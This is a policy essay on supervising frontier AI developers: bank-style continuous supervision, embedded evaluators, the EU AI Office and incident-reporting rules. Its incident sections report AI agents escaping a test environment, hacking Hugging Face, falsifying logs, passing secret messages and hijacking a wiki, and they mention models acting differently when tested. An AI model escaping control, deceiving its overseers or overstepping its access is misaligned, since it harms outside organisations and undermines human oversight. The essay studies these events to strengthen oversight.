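A review before release examines one model at one moment. Bank supervisors follow a bank from week to week, whether or not it is about to launch anything. Wills wants officials to follow frontier developers in the same way, with both information rights and discretion. Officials would need the information to know when to step in and the discretion to act if they saw a disaster coming.

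Wills has in mind a law that would bar developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of compute, unless they submit to supervision. Supervised developers could keep training and releasing models unless their supervisors intervened.

### The working cycle

If a state assigned a team of supervisors to Heron's developer, the team would spend most of its time reading reports. The largest American banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly figures on their business lines and risk controls. Heron's developer might report weekly on the compute each large training run has used and the alarms its monitoring software has raised, and quarterly on test results.

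Supervisors can collect some information automatically. FINRA, a private body that polices American brokerages under the SEC, collects automated reports of trades across the US securities markets and uses algorithms to check them for manipulation. AI supervisors could take a similar feed from the software a developer uses to monitor its own agents. Because such a feed needs data in a standard format, it would help supervisors find known patterns but would be poorly suited to finding problems nobody has described yet.

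Meetings help supervisors find problems that data feeds miss. Bank supervisors talk to people at every level, from the board down to specialists, and ask, for example, how a manager became comfortable with a decision. An AI developer's supervisor who reads in a report that Heron passed a test for helping with cyberattacks may learn in a meeting that the test's designer had wanted two more weeks.

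Supervisors also make unscheduled requests. They might pick one figure from the quarterly report and ask for every transcript behind it, including the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem before answering. A company would struggle to tidy up its records for a request it can't predict.

A deep examination takes longer and covers one subject. The Federal Reserve plans its supervision of each large bank in an annual cycle. Its examiners usually start with the bank's own process for finding and controlling risks, and go into the underlying data when a question is especially important or the bank's account looks wrong. At Heron's developer, examiners might ask who is authorized to stop a training run and whether anyone has ever done so, then rerun a test whose result surprised them. They might need a version of Heron trained without refusals, to see what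 it can do, or the training data, if they suspected tampering. They would rarely need the training algorithms, which are among the company's most valuable secrets.

If the examination found that the monitoring software doesn't cover the agents the company uses for its own research, the supervisors would probably raise this informally, and could describe how another developer solved it. If nothing changed, they could require a fix by a certain date. Wills would also let them delay a deployment, order changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Most disputes should end well before that, because a company that cooperates early can expect lighter oversight.

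Continuous inspection only works if supervisors are willing to escalate. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but hadn't made sure the bank fixed them quickly enough.

### How many supervisors, and where they sit

In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies (the parent companies of banking groups), or 120 to 160 people in total. A team that stays with one company learns who really makes the decisions and which reports to distrust.

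The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also gives its resident inspectors permanent offices at power plants. On-site offices make sense when inspectors have to look at pumps and valves, but close supervision doesn't require them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another American bank regulator, stations staff at large banks, while British regulators mostly don't. Nearly all the evidence about a language model is on computers, so supervisors could do most of their work from their own offices and visit the developer when they needed direct access to a model's weights.

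If each supervisor costs $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, a team of 20 costs $10 million. That is 0.5 per cent of revenue for Heron's developer and 2 per cent for a company just above the $500 million threshold in the American laws. Financial regulators normally recover such costs through fees on the companies they supervise. Supervision would also take up the developer's staff time and occasionally cause delays, which could easily cost more than the fees.

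### How well AI fits the bank and nuclear models

Dedicated teams that supervise continuously are rare outside finance and nuclear power. Those industries share five features that help explain this kind of supervision: companies profit from gaming fixed rules, outsiders struggle to understand their operations, danger can develop quickly, accidents do great damage, and there are few enough companies to watch closely. Politics probably explains some of it too, since nuclear accidents frighten voters. AI has some of the five features more clearly than others.

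A possible case of gaming is Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026, which said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. This is weak evidence of gaming, because the public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But a member of the public would have been more certain than Anthropic was that the speed-up was below twofold. Supervisors who can demand the private version don't have to rely on wording that a company chose for publication.

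AI developers are also hard to understand, and access may resolve less uncertainty at a developer than at a bank. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the private evidence its evaluators saw as open to several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

The case for continuous inspection is stronger on speed. If inspectors visit every T months and a problem starts at a random time between visits, it will on average be T/2 months old before they can find it. That is six months for an annual audit like the one in Illinois and half a week for a weekly report, provided the report covers the problem. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic broadly accepts this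 conclusion in a letter to a British parliamentary committee (White, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026).

Some dangers also arise long before release. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that nobody could have caught this by testing the finished model, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants to do embedded work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The point about timing is still right, and it is the best reason to supervise the company as well as review its models.

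The stakes are harder to establish. Governments know from experience what a banking crisis costs, whereas Wills accepts that many of the gravest risks from AI are still speculative. Wills argues that supervisors can begin by monitoring, which constrains developers very little, and use stronger powers if evidence of serious risk appears. That is a good argument for the information rights, but a legislature that wanted supervisors to stop deployments from the first day would need more confidence about the size of the risk.

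For now, there are few enough frontier AI developers to inspect continuously. The United States has only three to six, compared with 54 nuclear power plants and eight bank holding companies under the fullest supervision. Supervising six developers with teams the size of those used for banks would take 90 to 120 people. The number of developers may grow, since a small model like Heron Mini can reproduce much of what a large one does. If it does, regulators could supervise the largest developers closely and the rest more lightly, as they do with banks.

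### Supervising without an agreed measure of risk

Bank supervisors and banks share some measures of danger. One is value at risk, the amount that a portfolio's losses should stay below on, say, 99 days out of 100. Nuclear engineers estimate core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year of a reactor's operation. With measures like these, a supervisor can tell a company that a particular number is too high, and the company can contest the calculation. The measures can still mislead. Value at risk, for example, doesn't measure how large the loss will be on the hundredth day.

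Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore worries that people talk of "auditing" and "verifying" developers before the science can support it. Unlike a bank's loan book, a model may also behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it, an effect that Apollo Research has studied with OpenAI.

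Supporters of supervision reply that the lack of a measure makes flexible oversight more attractive, because a fixed rule needs something to measure. This argument is convincing for gathering information but less so for giving orders. If supervisors delay Heron by three months and the company's scientists dispute the reasons, neither side can point to an accepted standard. Orders would be easier to justify for failures that supervisors can establish without such a standard, like a promised test that nobody ran or a group of agents that nobody monitors.

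Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold may require judgment, even when the developer set the threshold itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could publish its disagreement, but under Wills's scheme a supervisor could have decided whether the models had crossed the threshold and required whatever precautions followed.

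### Who inspects developers now

The METR staff who assessed Anthropic are the closest thing a developer has to resident bank examiners. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the comparison in September 2026, when he committed the company to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had begun to receive this access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

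*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions. In the assessment published on 5 November, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removals and to list, in general terms, what was missing.

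OpenAI's programme is narrower. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November the company named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert human control, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out.
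- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect faults such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

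The terms differ between assessors. Transluce is unusually frank about its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides on any request for more access. It can also ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, can report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

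Apollo Research has a different restriction. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so publicly. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

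Critics told NPR that the arrangements fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The criticism is fair when the terms are compared with the promise, but they are still better than those of June 2026, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

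The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has powers that a developer can't withdraw. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to the source code. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). At a briefing on 11 September, quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

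The office has started to use these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed this in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the recipients. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

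The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of press reporting, links the requests to the Hugging Face attack and to a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts dispute whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents. The act applies to developers that place models on the EU market, a condition that is hard to apply to an agent that escaped during testing.

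| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary, from October 2026 | Voluntary pilots, from November 2026 | AI Act, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Agreed models, records and staff; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Information it requests; the model itself in a formal evaluation |
| Company veto over conclusions | No | Not for unfavourable findings, but Transluce can't report on internal-only models | No |
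| Redaction | Anthropic can require it; METR can disclose it | OpenAI can ask for it; assessors can explain its effect | The office must protect trade secrets |
| Publication | METR publishes | Assessors publish, under differing limits | No general duty to publish what it learns |
| Power over a deployment | None | None | Can require changes, restriction, withdrawal or recall |

METR therefore has much of the information that Wills wants supervisors to have, but none of the authority. The European AI Office, which does have the authority, must gather most of its information by writing to companies and waiting for answers. It may be trying to change this, since it has opened a survey for a workshop on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk.

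Other public bodies can't rely on private evaluators to pass on what they have seen. In November 2026 the chair of the House of Commons business committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment. On 4 December the company refused to supply the unredacted report or the missing information. In the letter, White accepts that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

### Capture, evasion and the other objections

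Regulatory capture occurs when officials come to serve the companies they regulate instead of the public. This can happen because supervisors hope for a well-paid job at the company, or because they spend years among its staff and adopt their views. Supervision makes capture more likely than fixed rules do, because supervisors have wide discretion and do much of their work confidentially.

Private evaluators face similar pressures. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. Goodfire has a different potential conflict of interest. Mowshowitz relays a press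 report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

A state supervisor with a legal right of access would at least not depend on the company's goodwill. For the remaining problems, bank and nuclear regulators have developed several remedies. They can reassign supervisors to a different company at least every five years, bar them for several years from working for a company they supervised, and have a second agency check their work. They can also conduct horizontal examinations, in which one team examines the same issue at several companies, so that unusual leniency towards one of them stands out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a similar exercise covering the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

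These remedies have drawbacks. Rotating supervisors loses some of the company-specific knowledge that dedicated teams are meant to build. A long ban on industry jobs will deter some of the few people who understand frontier models, and developers already pay far more than governments do.

On pay, Wills replies that governments can offer public service and real decision-making power. That will attract some people, and fees on developers could raise salaries for others. A regulator can also borrow expertise, as the AI Office already does by getting technical assistance from METR. But METR relies on developers for access to models and computing credits, so a regulator that depends on METR takes on part of the conflict of interest. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which suggests that outside money is available for this kind of work.

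Companies can also hide things. Financial firms make their staff discuss business on company email and phones so that supervisors can read the messages, but two people can still talk in a corridor. Supervisors also depend on the company to select and organise what they see, because even 20 people can't read everything. Evasion is easier still under a system of periodic reports, however, and a company caught concealing something can expect a much more intrusive investigation. These points suggest that access to internal messages, which OpenAI's assessors lack, should be a high priority for supervisors.

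Arbitrary discretion is a harder problem. Two supervisors may treat the same conduct differently, and a developer may not know in advance how to comply. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind Wills's proposal, would therefore allow supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, where the aim outweighs the danger of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could succeed. Wills thinks frontier AI meets these conditions. Courts can also check supervisors, as the EU's Court of Justice does when it reviews fines under the AI Act, although judges will find it hard to review a decision about risk when experts disagree on how to measure it. It would be sensible to require more justification as the burden on the developer rises, from very little for asking a question to a detailed written justification for delaying a release.

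The scope of supervision may also grow. Once a government has experts inside the leading developers, other ministries will want them to look into privacy, discrimination or other topical issues. Wills would confine supervisors to the most serious risks, which is easier if other regulators have the staff and powers to deal with the rest. The AI Office started with a broader remit because the AI Act also requires it to enforce copyright rules. Its first requests covered copyright, cybersecurity and safety, so the same small office has to read all the answers.

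Finally, every outsider with access to a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March, and had probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing. State supervisors could reduce the risk further by examining weights only on the developer's premises and never taking a copy. This protects the weights well but does less to protect what supervisors learn, since a supervisor who has spent a year at one developer may go straight to its competitor.

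## Receiving incident reports and deciding what to act on first

Few states have inspectors who follow a developer from week to week, so states usually learn of an accident when somebody reports it. California, New York, Illinois and the EU all require developers of the most capable models to report serious events. The American definitions of such events are narrow, though. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

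### What developers must report, and how fast

In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any one of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law's threshold for such a risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage.
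- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois use the same definition. The deadlines differ, as the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) shows for New York.

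| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers of any revenue | Same | Developers of systemic-risk models |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that it happened, or from learning enough to reasonably believe so | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
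| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Same | No separate rule |

The starting point of New York's 72-hour reporting period may matter more than its length. Suppose engineers see on a Monday that a model has falsified its logs, and the company's lawyers take three weeks to decide whether that is a critical safety incident. In California the company can argue that it discovered the incident only when the lawyers finished, but in New York the 72 hours probably started on Monday.

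The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets reporting deadlines for companies that signed it: two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signatories must also watch the press, research papers and incident databases for problems involving their models, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. They update the AI Office every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Article 73 of the Act sets a separate duty for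 high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on incidents covers only that duty.

The reports also differ in content. A European report covers the chain of events, the harm, the root cause and the corrective measures. An American one needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, Institute for Law & AI, 2026) lists information that officials would want but an American report can omit: how hard it was to escape the test environment, how long the developer took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings.

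Keeping incident reports secret makes developers more willing to file them but limits what anyone else can learn. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Because there are so few frontier developers, a detailed summary will often reveal which company it concerns. The European Commission tries to reassure companies by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, leaves open whether reports will be treated that way in practice.

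The United States has no federal equivalent. In October 2026 the leaders of the White House's AI task force warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of them, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force discussed no new rules at its first official meeting, so companies have no definition or deadline for judging whether a notification is late. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* suggests that the task force and the industry work out notification procedures together.

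### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and ran the agents without direct internet access. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) attributed this to an extreme focus on a narrow goal. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

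Hugging Face was the first to act, and probably the first to notice. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it stopped the intrusion, told law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July. In its statement, OpenAI credits its security team with discovering the activity internally. But people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI did not notice the days-long hack, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Both accounts can be true if the team found the traces after Hugging Face had ended the attack.

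OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity earlier, in May, but the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. Outsiders therefore cannot tell when the reporting period under a rule like New York's would have begun.

OpenAI worked with Hugging Face on the investigation, told the maker of the flawed software, and briefed its own Safety and Security Committee. It also began notifying the owners of other accounts its agents had used. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned article, quotes a Commission official as saying that OpenAI had informed Brussels before going public. OpenAI then deactivated the prototype and tightened its research infrastructure, accepting that this would slow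 its work. CalMatters's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general subpoenaed the company and, in November, sued it, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack.

### The same incident under each definition

Three of California's four categories do not apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agents had escaped OpenAI's control, but loss of control counts only if it injures someone.

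In July, Arnold and Llerena went through the conditions of the fourth category. They thought the agents might have used deception, but had no public evidence that the agents had tried to hide their actions. The test condition was arguably met, since OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking in a closed environment, not deception or an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy, because the damage was limited.

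At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month METR and Redwood reported that agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to show. The last condition also looks easier to meet on a close reading, because it concerns risk rather than harm done. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk covers three kinds of conduct, including an unsupervised cyberattack and escape from the developer's control. A developer in the same position today would be wise to report, but it would still have a reasonable argument for not doing so, which is a flaw in a rule meant to give early warning.

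An attack on another company's servers fits the EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, so OpenAI would have had five days to report it after learning that its models were involved, if the AI Act covers the incident at all. OpenAI has filed a European report on a different incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not give the filing date, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed the report "without undue delay". According to Mission Local, California's law did not cover the wiki incident either.

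In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Arnold and Llerena would require reports of stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, and of other events that reveal unexpected capabilities or failed safeguards. To keep this manageable, they suggest a brief notice at first and a full report once the developer has dealt with the emergency. This is better than SB 53's present fourth category, which requires a developer to investigate deception and catastrophic risk before it knows whether it owes a report, even though the report was supposed to prompt that investigation.

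### Stopping while someone finds out what happened

An early report gives officials a chance to stop an activity before it does more damage. So far, developers themselves have decided whether to stop. On 20 September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, and it resumed on 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

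The pause lasted 11 days. If the event was reportable and OpenAI discovered the problem on the day it stopped work, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 5 October, four days after work resumed. New York's 72-hour deadline would have left its officials about a week to ask questions before the restart. A state that wants to influence a restart therefore needs the shorter deadline and a report that describes what the developer has changed.

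### When reports outnumber staff

Wider definitions of an incident produce more reports. The narrow American definitions may bring in only a few reports from developers, but California also invites the public to submit reports through its reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. Beyond that, it has not yet decided how to sort the information, and Ziosi and colleagues expect that choice to shape how it manages AI risk for years.

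Suppose a supervisor receives 500 reports a month and can investigate 100. The backlog grows by 400 a month, so after six months 2,400 reports are waiting. If officials take them in order of arrival, a report that comes in then will wait

2,400 ÷ 100 = 24 months

The wait lengthens by four months every month. Doubling the staff would cut it to nine months at the same point, but the backlog would still be growing. If Heron's developer reported in July that its agents had falsified their logs, an official would open the file two years later, when Heron might well be obsolete.

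These numbers are invented, but supervisors are likely to be short of staff. The Next Web reported that the EU's enforcement unit had 36 people when its powers began in August 2026. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which counts incidents and hazards worldwide from all kinds of AI, recorded about 20 a month in 2018 and more than 500 a month by late 2023. Only some of those would reach any one supervisor.

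### Simulating four ways to choose

Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated a supervisor with too many reports. An average month brings 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from crowdsourced testing events and 5 from experts. Each report has a cost to investigate, a potential damage (d), and an "accessibility" (a) between 0 and 1 for how easily someone could run into the problem or exploit it. The last two give a priority score:

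p = ln(1 + a × d)

The supervisor watches for three months, then works for a year with half the capacity it would need to handle every report. It takes reports in order of arrival under the first policy and at random under the second. Under the third, it selects the set of reports with the highest total priority that fits its capacity. The fourth does the same but gives extra weight to a varied set of risks, so that security reports, for instance, can't crowd out all the others. Cebrian and colleagues ran each policy 100 times. The last column below divides each policy's average damage by its average cost, both in the simulation's own arbitrary units.

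| Policy | Average potential damage per report handled | Average cost per report | Damage addressed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 | 8.60 | 21 |
| Random | 205 | 8.17 | 25 |
| Priority | 559 | 11.18 | 50 |
| Priority with diversity | 458 | 9.67 | 47 |

Ranking reports by priority more than doubles the damage that a given budget addresses, though it means handling fewer reports because the serious ones take longer. Selecting for diversity as well reduces that efficiency by only about 5 per cent, which seems worthwhile for seeing more kinds of problem.

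Cebrian and colleagues then let each group's reporting depend on how officials respond. A group reports more the next month if officials handle a larger share of its reports than it expects, and less if they handle a smaller share. Suppose users expect officials to handle half of their reports, officials handle 30 per cent, and each month users adjust by a fifth of the gap. Their willingness to report then falls by 4 per cent a month, and halves in about 17 months. In the simulation, experts became more willing to report, while users and crowdsourced testers gave up. Security and alignment problems declined because officials dealt with them, but problems with content moderation and user experience came back. A supervisor who judged only by the incoming reports could mistake the drop in users' reports for an improvement.

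Much of this follows from the simulation's assumptions. Cebrian and colleagues gave expert reports a damage scale five times that of user reports, so a policy that ranks by damage was bound to favour expert reports. They also assumed that experts never report privacy problems and that users never report security flaws. The Hugging Face agents would have been hard to fit into this scheme because the victim reported them. The simulation also has reports arrive independently, but one bad update to a popular chatbot could produce thousands of complaints about the same fault in a day.

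The test on real data removes only some of the doubt. Cebrian and colleagues took 152,296 ChatGPT conversations that had been flagged as toxic and compared two of the policies, ranking by priority and order of arrival. They calculated damage by multiplying a software tool's toxicity score by 500. The priority policy dealt with the high-scoring conversations first, as any rule that sorts by score would. The score can also miss serious harm, since a courteous answer recommending a fatal dose of a medicine would have scored close to zero.

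A simulation like this can show that a plausible mechanism, such as reporters becoming discouraged, is enough to distort what a supervisor sees, but not how strong the effect is in California or Brussels. Cebrian and colleagues call their models simplified and want to refine them with data from real supervisors.

Supervisors also have reason to be cautious about copying the scoring formula. The logarithm keeps extreme cases from dominating, but the priority policy adds up the logarithms. Two reports with a × d of 90 have a combined score of 9.0, while one report with a × d of 5,000 scores 8.5. If the pair costs no more to investigate than the single report, the pair takes priority, although the single report represents almost 28 times as much expected damage. A supervisor trying to reduce total harm would do better to rank reports by a × d divided by cost.

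### Reading everything briefly

Someone has to look at every report before the reports can be ranked. Suppose the supervisor with 500 reports a month has ten investigators, who together work 200 days a month and spend two days on each case. Spending 20 minutes on each report first would take about 21 of those days. That would leave time for 90 investigations instead of 100, but an urgent report would no longer go unread for two years.

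In those 20 minutes an investigator could merge duplicates and check whether the harm is continuing, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the same model is running elsewhere. The July incident would have ranked high on the first day even if it had done little damage, because nobody knew whose agents were involved or whether they had gone elsewhere. Few of these answers would be on California's short form, so officials would have to call the developer.

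Most of the other 410 reports will never get a full investigation, and some will have been misjudged. The supervisor could use ten of its 90 monthly investigations to check a random sample of the 410. If none of the 120 reports sampled over a year proved serious, officials could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2.5 per cent of these lower-priority reports were serious. That could still mean ten serious reports a month, so the sampling would have to continue. Officials could also tell everyone who sent a report what happened to it. A short reply takes little time and may keep users reporting even when nobody can investigate their case, though Cebrian and colleagues did not test that.

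## Restricting who may use a model and for what

A supervisor with too few staff to review its incident reports can try to reduce incidents by forbidding the uses most likely to cause them. For example, if a hospital bars its doctors from asking a chatbot about drug doses, and they obey, it no longer has to check the doses the chatbot suggests. But the hospital loses any benefit the model would have provided, and it is unlikely to hear about doctors who keep asking despite the ban.

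### Bans by legislatures and regulators

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain AI practices since 2 February 2025. Several of the prohibitions concern face recognition and other biometric systems, but a company could violate some of the others with a language model. A company may not use AI to manipulate people, or exploit their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also may not use AI to score people on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in an unrelated context. National authorities can fine a company that violates Article 5 up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

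The act also bans inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, this covers only inferences from biometric data such as a face or a voice. A ban with fines this large has to be precise, which tends to leave close substitutes legal. For example, an employer can't use software to detect signs of anger in staff on video calls, but Article 5 doesn't stop it from using a language model to search their emails for anger.

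Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, restricts a use of AI that many people want. It forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work but can't let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. The state's licensing department can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some therapy apps had blocked users in states with such laws, while others had changed nothing and were waiting for legal clarity. Because many of these laws don't cover general chatbots, people who lose access to a therapy app may turn to a chatbot that wasn't built for therapy.

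That person may lose something valuable. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues assigned 210 adults to four weeks with a therapy chatbot or to a waiting list. Among chatbot users with depression, symptoms fell by 51 per cent on average, much more than in the waiting-list group. But the comparison group received no treatment, and because staff monitored the chatbot's messages, the trial is better evidence for supervised use than for an unmonitored app.

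Regulators can act faster than legislatures. On 20 March 2023 a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority issued the emergency order described earlier, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. They also found that the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose.

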